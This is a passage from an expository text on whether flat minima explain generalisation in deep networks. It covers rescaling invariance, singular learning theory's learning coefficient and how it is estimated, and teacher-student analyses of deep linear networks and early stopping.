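Many networks use the *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying the input to a ReLU by 10 multiplies its output by 10. So if we multiply the weights going into a layer of ReLU units by 10 and divide the weights coming out of it by 10, the network computes the same function.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this rescaling to criticise the idea that flat minima generalise better. Multiplying one layer by $c$ and dividing the next by $c$ divides the curvature along the first layer's weights by $c^2$ and multiplies it by $c^2$ along the next layer's. A suitable $c$ therefore makes the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as one likes. In a network with several layers, rescaling can make all the non-zero eigenvalues large at once, except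 for at most as many as there are weights in the smallest layer. So for every minimum that generalises well, there is a much sharper one that generalises equally well.

Rescaling the weights also undermines a measure based on the largest rise in loss within a small distance of the minimum. If we shrink one layer until its weights are smaller than that distance, the neighbourhood includes a network in which that layer is all zeros. That network ignores its input, so its loss is high.

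The 2018 paper contains the simplest example, a chain of two weights whose output is $w_2 w_1 x$. If the inputs have unit variance and the true slope is 1, the best fits are the pairs with $w_1 w_2 = 1$. These pairs form a curved valley where the Hessian has eigenvalues $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ and 0.

| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | Slope of the fitted line | Non-zero eigenvalue | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
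| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 | −4.61 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 | −9.21 |

Zhang and colleagues use minus the log of the non-zero eigenvalue as the entropy of this model. This entropy falls without bound as the weights become more unequal. (They write that it goes "to infinity", but it goes to minus infinity.) All these points make the same predictions, so the entropy at a minimum cannot by itself determine how well the model generalises. They acknowledge this and suggest that entropy still tracked test error in their experiments because ordinary training keeps the layers balanced. The next section tests that explanation.

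Measuring volume instead of curvature does not help on its own. In the valley, the region where the slope $w_1 w_2$ is within a small $\delta$ of 1 has infinite area. The strip from $w_1 = 1$ to $w_1 = 10$ has area $2\delta\ln 10$. The strip from 10 to 100 is thinner but longer and has the same area, as does every further tenfold stretch. Dinh and colleagues proved that the volume of the low-loss region is also infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, unless one of the layers is all zeros, and the argument extends to deeper networks. Measured by volume, all these minima are therefore equally and infinitely flat. The volume is finite only with a prior or some other limit on the size of the weights.

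### Does the entropy survive a change of coordinates?

Zhang and colleagues thought they had an answer to Dinh and colleagues. Their entropy comes from the determinant of the Hessian, and "thus is invariant to reparameterization". There is some truth in this. The determinant measures volume, so it stays the same when we rotate the axes or make any other change that preserves volume. But rescaling two layers preserves volume only if they have the same number of weights. If we multiply a layer of $n_1$ weights by $c$ and divide a layer of $n_2$ weights by $c$, the entropy changes by

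$$\Delta s = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{N}\ln c.$$

In the 2018 image classifier, only ReLU units lie between a layer of 100 weights and the final layer of 20 weights. Multiplying the larger layer by 10 and dividing the smaller one by 10 therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged. If none of the eigenvalues were zero, this rescaling would raise $s$ by $80/1320 \times 2.3 \approx 0.14$, which would lower the free energy by 0.37 at $\alpha \approx 0.38$.

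In the two-weight chain, the layers are the same size, and the determinant is constant along the valley because it is zero everywhere. Zhang and colleagues discard the zero eigenvalue to get a finite entropy. This leaves only the curvature across the valley, which changes from point to point.

The probability of a region does stay the same under any relabelling of the parameters. For example, suppose the coin from earlier comes up tails after three heads, and the prior on $p$ is flat. We can describe the coin by $p$ or by its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. To keep the same model, we have to convert the prior density along with the coordinate, so a flat density in $p$ becomes a density proportional to $p(1-p)$ in log-odds.

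| Quantity | Using $p$ | Using log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the total training loss at the best fit, $p = 0.75$ | 21.3 | 0.75 |
| Value of $p$ at the peak of the posterior | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Laplace estimate of the evidence | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| Exact evidence | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Posterior probability that $p > 0.9$ | 0.081 | 0.081 |

The exact evidence and the probability of any range of $p$ are the same in both columns, but the curvature differs by a factor of 28. The peak of the posterior also moves, because a density is probability per unit of the coordinate, and the coordinate has changed.

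Smith and Le replied to Dinh and colleagues that anyone who rescales the parameters must also rescale the prior, or the model changes. In Smith and Le's formula, the curvature appears only as a ratio to the strength of the prior. If we write a weight as $\theta = 10\eta$, the curvature and the prior strength $\kappa$ both grow by a factor of 100, so their ratio does not change. Smith and Le concede in a footnote that some reparameterisations change the Laplace estimate of the evidence, as in the coin table, although the evidence itself does not depend on the coordinates.

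Their reply covers a change of coordinates, which is different from moving along the valley. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are two settings of the same model under the same prior. If $\kappa = 0.1$, the prior density at (10, 0.1) is less than 1% of the density at (1, 1), so a Bayesian considers the balanced weights more probable. But this is no reason to expect them to predict better. Prediction depends on the total probability of all the settings that compute a given function, which can't be determined from the width at one of them.

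### Measures designed to ignore rescaling

Other researchers have tried to define flatness so that rescaling makes no difference. *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) traces the problem to a seldom-stated assumption. Comparing curvatures requires a *metric*, a rule for measuring the distance between two settings of the parameters. The usual rule treats a change of 0.1 in any weight as the same distance. If we state the rule and transform it along with the parameters, flatness no longer depends on the coordinates. But someone still has to choose the rule, and different rules can rank the same minima differently.

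*Relative flatness* multiplies curvature by the squared size of the weights. In the two-weight chain, the curvature along $w_1$ is $w_2^2$, and multiplying by $w_1^2$ gives $(w_1w_2)^2 = 1$ at every point in the valley. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) proves that rescaling whole layers or single neurons in a ReLU network does not change a measure of this kind.

Practitioners often replace the exact measure with a simpler upper bound, which can bring the problem back. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studied one such bound for the last layer of a classifier. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the bound can grow without limit. Even the common convention of setting one class's weights to zero doubles the bound on average, compared with weights centred on zero.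 Other researchers had already used the bound to certify that classifiers were robust and to test whether flatness causes generalisation. When Opazo trained equivalent versions of the same classifier to reduce the bound, their predictions diverged. Subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights removed this particular dependence.

### Flat directions

With more parameters than examples, most directions at a perfect fit are flat. For a model with one numerical output and squared error, each training example adds curvature only along the direction in which its own prediction changes fastest, so $P$ examples produce at most $P$ non-zero eigenvalues. At $\alpha = 0.1$, at least nine directions in ten have zero curvature. With several outputs, each example can constrain one direction per output. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, $s$ is infinite at every such minimum,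 and we cannot rank them by free energy.

About 10% of the eigenvalues in the 2018 experiments were small negative numbers, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether these came from rounding error or from saddle points. They ignored every eigenvalue smaller than the magnitude of the most negative one. If the most negative was −0.001, for example, they would ignore everything below 0.001.

This makes the entropy finite, but the measured entropy can fall when a basin widens. A direction with curvature 0.0011 adds $\tfrac12\ln(1/0.0011) \approx 3.4$ to the sum in the entropy. If its curvature falls to 0.0009, the basin is slightly wider, but the rule drops the direction and it adds nothing. The threshold also depends on one extreme eigenvalue, which may differ from run to run. Zhang and colleagues themselves wrote that flat minima with zero eigenvalues need "a more nuanced metric".

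Smith and Le had already proposed a more natural threshold for points that are not exactly minima. They count only directions in which the curvature is at least as large as the prior's. The logarithm of the ratio of the two curvatures is zero at this threshold, so a direction that crosses it causes no jump. In Bayesian terms, the posterior is as wide as the prior in any direction that the data do not constrain, so that direction has an Occam factor of 1 and contributes nothing.

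### The temperature is lower than 1/α

Counting the flat directions as if the data constrained them also exaggerates the temperature. As we saw, a typical posterior sample in a quadratic basin has a loss $1/(2\alpha) = N/(2P)$ above the bottom, because each of the $N$ directions adds $1/(2P)$, whatever its curvature. With 10 parameters per example, that is 5 *nats* per example (a nat is the unit of loss when we use natural logarithms). Guessing at random among ten classes gives a loss of only $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. So if the data constrained all $N$ directions, a typical posterior sample would fit the training images much worse than guessing.

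The data constrain far fewer than $N$ directions. In the others, a posterior sample can vary as far as the prior allows, which affects the prior penalty but not the fit. If the data constrain $k$ directions, the training error of a typical sample is about $k/(2P)$ above the minimum. For example, if a model with $10^8$ parameters learns from $10^7$ images and this gap is about 0.05 nats, then $k$ is about $10^6$, or 1% of the parameters. The temperature that governs the trade-off is then closer to $k/P = 0.1$ than to $N/P = 10$. The argument for wide basins can therefore still hold in a very large network, but it applies much less strongly than the number of parameters per example would suggest.

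### The learning coefficient

Counting constrained directions works only when each direction is either curved or completely flat, which is not the case near many minima of a network. *Singular learning theory*, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, replaces the count with a measure of how the volume of good parameters shrinks as we demand a better fit. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameters near a minimum that have a loss within $\epsilon$ of the loss at the minimum, where loss means the expected loss on new data rather than the training loss. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, $V(\epsilon)$ behaves like $\epsilon$ raised to a power called the *learning coefficient*. The literature writes this coefficient as $\lambda$, but we write it as $\Lambda$ because $\lambda$ already stands for curvature.

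| Loss | Location | Number of parameters | Volume within $\epsilon$ is proportional to | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $w = 0$ | 1 | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ | (0, 0) | 2 | $\epsilon$ | 1 |
| $(w_1w_2 - 1)^2$ | anywhere in the valley | 2 | $\epsilon^{1/2}$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | (0, 0) | 2 | $\epsilon^{1/2}\ln(1/\epsilon)$ | 1/2 |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | (0, 0) | 2 | $\epsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 |

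In a quadratic bowl with $N$ parameters, $\Lambda = N/2$. A smaller $\Lambda$ means that good parameters are more plentiful. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes $\Lambda$ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a minimum twice as precisely, because the volume shrinks by a factor of $2^\Lambda$ when $\epsilon$ halves.

For the two-weight chain in the third row of the table, the learning coefficient is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), although the non-zero eigenvalue is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of parameters leaves the learning coefficient unchanged. Such a change stretches or shrinks small volumes by a bounded factor, which alters the constant in front of $\epsilon^\Lambda$ but not the exponent.

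Half the number of non-zero eigenvalues also gives the right answer in the valley, but it fails in the fourth row, which is the loss of the same chain when the true slope is zero. The best fits are then the two axes, and both eigenvalues are zero where the axes cross. Counting eigenvalues gives $\Lambda = 0$ at that point, but the correct value is 1/2. A threshold for small eigenvalues cannot fix this, because the Hessian there contains no information about how the loss rises.

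The learning coefficient enters the free energy because of how the posterior concentrates. With $P$ examples, the likelihood strongly penalises parameters whose loss is more than about $1/P$ above the minimum. The remaining volume is proportional to $(1/P)^\Lambda$, and minus its logarithm is $\Lambda\ln P$. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the full result for the free energy, which Watanabe proved. In the notation used here, it is

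$$PF = Pu + \Lambda\ln P - (m-1)\ln\ln P + \text{a term that stays bounded},$$

where $u$ is the training error at the best parameters and $m$ is a whole number called the *multiplicity*, which records the extra logarithms in the volume. In the fourth row of the table, $m = 2$, and in the others it is 1. For a quadratic bowl, the second term is $\tfrac{N}{2}\ln P$. It is then the same for every basin, which is why the 2018 derivation could drop it and compare basins by curvature alone. In a network, $\Lambda$ can differ from basin to basin. For large $P$, a difference in $\Lambda$ outweighs a difference in curvature, which affects only the bounded term.

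Suppose one basin has a training error of 0.10 and $\Lambda = 50$, and another has a training error of 0.12 and $\Lambda = 20$. At $P = 1{,}000$, the first basin gains $1{,}000\times0.02 = 20$ in the exponent from its better fit, and the second gains $30\ln 1{,}000 \approx 207$ from its smaller $\Lambda$, so the second is far more probable. They are equally probable at about 14,400 examples, and the first is more probable beyond that. The trade-off between fit and width from the 2018 paper still favours width when data are scarce, but the number of parameters no longer appears in it.

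According to Levine, if the model can represent the truth exactly, the expected error of the Bayesian average on new data is also about $\Lambda/P$ above the lowest possible. In a quadratic bowl this excess is again $N/(2P)$. With $\Lambda = 50$ and 1,000 examples, it is 0.05 nats, however many parameters the model has.

Lau and colleagues criticise the 2018 paper and Smith and Le for relying on the log-determinant, which they call "ill-defined for neural networks". They accept that the Laplace formula works for a mild kind of degeneracy but say it fails in general. Their own formula, like the textbook Laplace result, holds as $P$ grows while the model stays the same size, which is the opposite of the undersampled case. The theorem doesn't specify how many examples are enough for a network with ten parameters per example, and the "bounded" term could be large when $N$ is large. The local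 version also assumes a minimum of the expected loss on new data, and an overparameterised network that has fitted its training set perfectly may not be at one.

Low $\Lambda$ also does not mean that a function is simple in any wider sense. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8)f_2(x).$$

Here $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. If $f_1$ is the truth, $\Lambda = 1/2$. If $f_2$ is the truth, $\Lambda = 1/16$, because $w^8$ barely changes near $w = 0$, so a wide range of values gives almost exactly the lookup table. The model therefore favours the more complicated function. Favouring small $\Lambda$ leads to good predictions only if the architecture makes the right functions easy to represent. A later section discusses whether SGD also tends towards small $\Lambda$.

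### Estimating it by local sampling

Mathematicians can calculate $\Lambda$ exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm for any polynomial in two parameters. Exact values are also known for *deep linear networks*, which multiply the input by one matrix after another without any ReLU. No one has calculated exact values for the transformers behind modern language models.

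Lau and colleagues therefore estimate $\Lambda$ by sampling. They start at the trained parameters $\theta^*$ and run a version of SGD with added random noise, called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. A pull towards $\theta^*$, whose strength they call $\gamma$, keeps the parameters close to the starting point. They also weaken the pull of the data by a factor $\beta = 1/\ln P$. The estimate is

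$$\hat\Lambda = P\beta\,\big(\text{average loss during the walk} - \text{loss at } \theta^*\big).$$

We can estimate $\Lambda$ by running the $N/(2P)$ calculation in reverse, starting from a measured rise in loss. *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) gives Watanabe's general rule that when the data's weight in the posterior is multiplied by $\beta$, the average loss is about $\Lambda/(\beta P)$ above the minimum. With 50,000 examples, $\beta = 1/10.8$ and a rise of 0.02, the estimate is $\Lambda \approx 50{,}000\times0.02/10.8 \approx 92$. For a network with a million parameters, the quadratic formula would give $N/2 = 500{,}000$.

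Lau and colleagues tested the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, and its estimates closely matched the theoretical values. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) pointed out that these theoretical values were the smallest that any best-fitting point could have, so they were only lower bounds for the particular point being measured. They built a stricter benchmark from generated points whose exact local values they could calculate. These included the most degenerate points of networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters and typical points of networks with up to about 10,000.

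Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five sampling methods. Each could give estimates that were right on average for some step size, but many plain Langevin runs diverged at those step sizes. Plain Langevin sampling also underestimated $\Lambda$ at the most degenerate points. Two methods that adapt the step size to each parameter worked over a wider range of settings and ranked networks correctly more often, but they overestimated $\Lambda$ at typical points. Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend one of these, RMSProp, because it fails visibly when the step size is too large, whereas plain Langevin sampling can return a plausible wrong answer. They have no theoretical explanation for why any of these methods work, since the standard proofs assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly, which is false for deep linear networks with more than one layer.

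Outside deep linear networks, the results depend heavily on settings that the theory does not fix. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that estimates for one trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's settings changed. The logarithm of the estimate varied linearly with the logarithm of $\gamma$. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) treats the distance the sampler may travel as part of the quantity being measured, so estimates at different distances describe the landscape at different scales. It recommends comparing several distances and warns that testing many settings does not prove the sampler has converged. As of November 2026, researchers still choose the settings by trying many combinations, and *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*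 (2026) leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work.

This may be good enough for comparing checkpoints of one network with fixed sampler settings, since only the order of the estimates matters. But weighing width against training error requires the actual value of $\Lambda$. With 50,000 examples, increasing $\Lambda$ from 50 to 500 raises its contribution to the free energy from 0.01 to 0.11 per example. An error of that size in the estimate could easily reverse the ranking of two basins whose training errors differ by 0.05.

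## What does a linear network show about width, weight size and stopping early?

A deep linear network has flat directions and rescalable layers like other deep networks, but it is simple enough that we can work out on paper which solutions predict well. In the model Zhang and colleagues studied, wide solutions tend to have low out-of-sample error because their weights are small.

### A teacher and a student

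In their set-up, a fixed rule called the *teacher* labels random inputs, and a network called the *student* learns from the labelled examples. The teacher is a row $\bar v$ of $N_i$ random weights with mean zero and variance 1. Its label for an input $x$ is $\bar v x$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Each input is a list of $N_i$ random numbers with variance $1/N_i$, so its length is about 1. The student predicts

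$$\hat y = W_2 W_1 x,$$

where the matrix $W_1$ turns the inputs into $N_h$ hidden values and the row $W_2$ combines these into one output. It learns by SGD on the squared error. Zhang and colleagues used 10 inputs, 7 hidden units and 5 examples, with $\sigma = 10^{-4}$, so the labels were almost free of noise.

The student has $7\times10 + 7 = 77$ weights, but its predictions depend only on the ten numbers in $v = W_2W_1$, its *overall map*. To fit a training example exactly, $v$ must satisfy one linear equation. With ten or more examples, only one $v$ gives the lowest training error (unless the inputs span fewer than ten dimensions), so every minimiser makes the same predictions. There are still infinitely many minimisers, because 67 of the 77 directions in weight space change $W_1$ and $W_2$ without changing $v$.

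With five examples, the equations fix $v$ in five directions and leave it free in the other five, so students can fit every example and still make different predictions on new inputs. Undersampling therefore depends on the ratio of examples to input dimensions, $P/N_i = 0.5$, rather than the much smaller ratio of examples to weights, $5/77 \approx 0.06$.

### The error of a perfect fit

The student's out-of-sample error is

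$$E = \frac{1}{N_i}\|\bar v - v\|^2 + \sigma^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. We can split both rows into a part $v^\parallel$ along the directions of the training inputs and a part $v^\perp$ perpendicular to all of them. If the student fits the examples and the noise is tiny, $v^\parallel \approx \bar v^\parallel$, and only the perpendicular parts contribute to the error. The examples contain no information about $\bar v^\perp$, so $v^\perp$ is as likely to point away from it as towards it. On average, the two squared lengths simply add:

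$$\langle E\rangle = \frac{1}{N_i}\left(\|\bar v^\perp\|^2 + \|v^\perp\|^2\right) + \sigma^2.$$

Since $\|v\|^2 \approx \|\bar v^\parallel\|^2 + \|v^\perp\|^2$, this becomes

$$\langle E\rangle = \frac{1}{N_i}\left(\|\bar v^\perp\|^2 - \|\bar v^\parallel\|^2\right) + \frac{1}{N_i}\|v\|^2 + \sigma^2.$$

Only $\|v\|^2$ depends on the student, so among students that fit the same examples, the average error rises linearly with the squared norm of the overall map.

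With ten inputs and five examples, each part of the teacher's squared norm is about 5. The terms in the bracket then cancel, and the error is about $\|v\|^2/10$. The smallest map that fits the examples has $\|v\|^2 = 5$ and an error of 0.5. A student that fits the examples but also has a squared norm of 3 in the unseen directions has $\|v\|^2 = 8$ and an error of 0.8. A student that always answers zero has an error of 1, so a perfect fit does worse than that when $\|v\|^2$ is above 10.

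### Why width tracks the error

The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues. For this network, with half the squared error as the loss, it is

$$\operatorname{tr}H = \|W_2\|^2\|X\|^2 + \|W_1X\|^2,$$

where the columns of $X$ are the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that minus the logarithm of this trace closely followed the entropy. They could compute the entropy without a threshold, because a perfect fit to five examples has exactly five non-zero eigenvalues.

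The trace depends on the two layers separately, so rescaling them changes it without changing any prediction, as in the two-weight chain. In practice, training restricts how unequal the layers can become. Under gradient descent with very small steps on all the data, both layers' squared norms change at the same rate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_2\|^2 = \frac{d}{dt}\|W_1\|^2 = \frac{2}{\tau}\,(y - vX)X^{\mathsf T}v^{\mathsf T}.$$

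Here $y$ is the row of training labels and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The difference $\|W_2\|^2 - \|W_1\|^2$ therefore never changes. *Depth Improves Training-Time Scaling for Difficult Tasks in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) proves the stronger result that, with any number of layers, the matrix $W_kW_k^{\mathsf T} - W_{k+1}^{\mathsf T}W_{k+1}$ stays fixed for each pair of neighbouring layers. Standard initialisation methods give the layers roughly equal norms, and gradient descent keeps them roughly equal.

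If that matrix is exactly zero, then $\|W_1\|^2 = \|W_2\|^2 = \|v\|$, and the trace becomes

$$\operatorname{tr}H = \|v\|\left(\|X\|^2 + \frac{\|vX\|^2}{\|v\|^2}\right).$$

A larger overall map then generally means a steeper basin. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) reports a related 2024 result that, for a product of two matrices, the smallest-norm, balanced and flattest solutions are the same if sharpness is measured by a scaled version of the trace.

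Suppose the five inputs are perpendicular and have length 1. The table gives the trace for the two students described above, first with balanced layers and then after rescaling unbalances them.

| Student | Error | Trace, balanced | Trace, $W_2$ doubled and $W_1$ halved | Trace, $W_2$ halved and $W_1$ doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\|v\|^2 = 5$ | 0.5 | 13.4 | 45.3 | 11.7 |
| $\|v\|^2 = 8$ | 0.8 | 15.9 | 57.0 | 10.6 |

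When the layers are balanced, the better student has the smaller trace. But rescaling changes the trace far more than the difference between the students does, and in the last column it gives the better student the larger trace.

The simulations fit this account. From balanced starting weights, the out-of-sample error correlated with the entropy, the trace and the weight norm, and it followed the predicted straight line in the norm. When Zhang and colleagues started the layers with random asymmetries between 1 and 100, the correlations with entropy and trace weakened, but the correlation with the norm did not. (Their text says that solutions with lower norm have "lower trace and entropy", but a lower trace means a higher entropy.)

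Basin width is therefore a proxy for small weights here, and a good one only while the layers are balanced. Zhang and colleagues make this point about the linear network, and suggest that a similar mechanism may work alongside others in nonlinear networks. All the student networks compared fit their examples perfectly, so the experiment does not test whether a wider basin can make up for a worse fit.

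### What the starting weights and the noise each contribute

The differences between these students come from their random starting weights. The gradient of one example's loss with respect to $W_1$ is a column of numbers times that example's input. Every step therefore moves $W_1$ only along the directions of the training inputs, whatever the batch. The perpendicular part of $W_1$ keeps its starting value, and at the end of training

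$$v^\perp = W_2\,W_1^\perp(0).$$

Gradient noise can't remove $W_1^\perp(0)$, and it can affect $v^\perp$ only by changing the size or direction of $W_2$. If $W_1$ starts close enough to zero, the student ends near the smallest map that fits the examples, whatever the batch size.

Noise does affect the balance between the layers. Zhang and colleagues expected SGD with a small learning rate to behave like full gradient descent and roughly keep whatever balance it started with. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2023), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved that the noise pulls the layers towards balance. For a chain of two weights $u$ and $w$,

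$$\frac{d}{dt}|u^2-w^2| = -\frac{\eta}{b}\,C_0\,|u^2-w^2|,$$

where $C_0$ is the variance, across examples, of the derivative of the loss with respect to the product $uw$. With a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 10 and $C_0 = 1$, the imbalance halves about every 690 steps. Plain gradient descent keeps it fixed, and gradient descent with added random noise of equal strength in all directions lets the weights drift ever further along the valley. So even at a small learning rate, SGD and gradient descent can end in different places if training lasts long enough.

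The pull weakens as the student fits its examples, because $C_0$ then approaches zero. In the undersampled 2018 network, the pull disappears when the fit is perfect. This may be why unbalanced initialisations still spoiled the correlation with width.

The noise persists if the labels contain errors that the network cannot fit. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) reports that the intermediate layers of deep linear networks trained on MNIST converged to the same norm even when they started with different norms. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, calculated where this process ends in a deep linear network, assuming that SGD with a small learning rate converges to the minimum where the gradients of individual batches vary least. In their calculation, the final sharpness does not depend on the starting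 weights. If the network has one output, this minimum is also the flattest, because the variation in the gradients is then proportional to the trace of the Hessian.

With several outputs, SGD finds the flattest minimum only if the label noise is equally strong in every output. For a very deep network with two outputs, the formula of Xu and colleagues gives a final trace about 3 times the lowest possible when one output is 10 times as noisy as the other, and about 25 times when it is 100 times as noisy. They also observed sharper solutions under uneven label noise in ordinary nonlinear networks, including transformers. In a linear network, switching from SGD to full gradient descent stopped the sharpening.

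For the one-output student, this leaves gradient noise little chance to improve predictions. It lasts when there are more than $N_i$ noisy examples, but then all the minima make the same predictions, so moving to a flatter one changes nothing. When there are fewer than $N_i$ examples, the minima do predict differently, but the noise fades as the student fits them. (Adding fresh noise to the labels at every step would avoid this, but that is not ordinary training.)

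### Learning one direction at a time

In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (2017), Advani and Saxe, who also co-wrote the 2018 paper, worked out how the error of a linear student changes during training. The student has a single row of weights, so $N = N_i$ and $\alpha = P/N_i$. It learns by gradient descent on all the data, with steps small enough to treat time as continuous.

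The inputs have $N_i$ perpendicular principal directions, the eigenvectors of $XX^{\mathsf T}$. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ measures how much the training inputs vary along direction $j$. It is also the curvature of the total training loss along that direction, if the loss is half the squared error. If the teacher's weights have variance 1 and the student's starting weights have variance $\sigma_0^2$, the average out-of-sample error at time $t$ is

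$$E(t) = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{j}\left[(1+\sigma_0^2)\,e^{-2\lambda_jt/\tau} + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda_j}\left(1-e^{-\lambda_jt/\tau}\right)^2\right].$$

The first term in the square brackets is the error from not yet having learned the teacher's weight in that direction, and it shrinks during training. The second term is the error from fitting label noise, and it grows from zero to $\sigma^2/\lambda_j$. When $\lambda_j$ is small, the examples only weakly constrain the weight in that direction, so a small error in the labels produces a large error in the weight.

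If $\lambda_j = 0$, no training input has a component along direction $j$, so the weight in that direction never changes. Advani and Saxe call these directions the *frozen subspace*. When $\alpha < 1$, they make up a fraction $1-\alpha$ of all directions. The weights in these directions add a fixed error but cannot overfit.

For the other directions, we can find the best moment to stop by minimising the square bracket. With zero starting weights, this gives

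$$t^* = \frac{\tau}{\lambda}\ln\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

when the error from that direction is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$. Suppose $\sigma^2 = 0.2$. The error in every direction starts at 1.

| Curvature $\lambda$ | Best stopping time | Error when stopped then | Error after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $4.05\tau$ | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 1 | $1.79\tau$ | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 4 | $0.76\tau$ | 0.05 | 0.05 |

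Full training doubles the student's initial error in the direction with curvature 0.1. It increases the error in any direction where $\lambda$ is below $\sigma^2$. Stopping early gives a much lower error than full training at a curvature of 0.1, but makes almost no difference at a curvature of 4.

In practice, training stops in all directions at once. Stopping at $2\tau$ gives a total error of 0.95 for the three directions, compared with 0.88 if each could stop at its own best time and 2.25 after full training. A single stopping time works fairly well because the directions that overfit most are also the slowest to learn.

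The training error keeps falling throughout, so the best student here stops short of the global minimum, as the 2018 paper proposed for networks in general. Basin width cannot be the reason, because this student's Hessian is the same everywhere, which makes the entropy $s$ a constant in the free energy $F = u + (h-s)/\alpha$. The prior penalty $h$, which favours small weights, moves the Bayes-optimal parameters away from the best fit. Within a basin, the directions that cause the most overfitting are the flattest ones that the data still constrain.

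### The peak where examples equal parameters

The total error depends on how many directions have each curvature. For random inputs and a large network, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between $(1-\sqrt\alpha)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt\alpha)^2$. The smallest is about 0.09 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and about 0.17 at $\alpha = 2$, but at $\alpha = 1$ the range reaches zero, so the student has many directions with tiny curvature, where $\sigma^2/\lambda$ is very large.

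The table gives the out-of-sample error with $\sigma^2 = 0.2$ and weights that start at zero. The last column uses the best *L2 penalty*, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss.

| Examples per parameter α | Error after full training | Error with the best L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 0.60 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.56 |
| 1.1 | 2.20 | 0.52 |
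| 2 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

A student that always outputs zero has an error of 1.2, so with 0.9 examples per parameter, full training gives a higher error than no training. Adding or removing examples lowers the error, as does making the student larger or smaller. With the best penalty, the error has no peak and falls steadily as the number of examples grows.

In these results, the peak occurs when the number of examples equals the number of parameters that affect the predictions. The 2018 student's predictions depend only on its ten-entry overall map, so its peak is at 10 examples, even though it has 77 weights.

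If the teacher's weights and the noise are Gaussian, the best L2 penalty is Bayes-optimal in this model, so no learning method can beat it. Stopping training in each direction at its own best time would match it exactly. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) found that a single well-chosen stopping time came within 3% of the best penalty when $\sigma^2 = 0.2$, with the largest gap near $\alpha = 1$.

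That result depends on the data. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) cites a proof by Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani that, for certain linear problems, gradient descent stopped at a suitable time has at most 1.69 times the error of the penalised solution. The paper also shows that, in some cases, the best penalty can be nearly as accurate as is statistically possible while early stopping cannot. For classification, *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) found that both the loss and the error rate on new data grew once gradient descent began to fit every example.

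This kind of overfitting also requires the student to train on the same examples repeatedly. Advani and Saxe point out that if each example is used only once, its gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the out-of-sample error, so training longer on fresh examples does not overfit.

### Small starting weights

Stopping early keeps the weights close to where they started, so it helps only if they started somewhere sensible. For nearly noise-free labels and $\alpha < 1$, the error is about

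$$E \approx (1+\sigma_0^2)(1-\alpha) + \sigma^2.$$

With half as many examples as parameters, starting weights as large as the teacher's raise the error from about 0.5 to about 1.0. More training does not remove the extra error, because it lies in the frozen directions. When there are more examples than parameters ($\alpha > 1$), no directions are frozen, and with enough training the starting weights no longer affect the error.

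Advani and Saxe showed that, in deep linear networks with one output and small starting weights, depth only speeds up or slows down learning in all directions by the same factor, so frozen directions stay frozen. But a deep network with tiny weights starts near a saddle point and learns very slowly at first, so training quickly conflicts with predicting well.

Advani and Saxe then tested whether the same pattern appears in nonlinear networks. A teacher ReLU network with 30 hidden units labelled 300 noisy examples with 15 inputs each. When they trained only the students' output weights, overfitting peaked at around 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples. With the best stopping time, the largest student, with 16,326 hidden units, did best. After very long training, the best student had about 60 hidden units.

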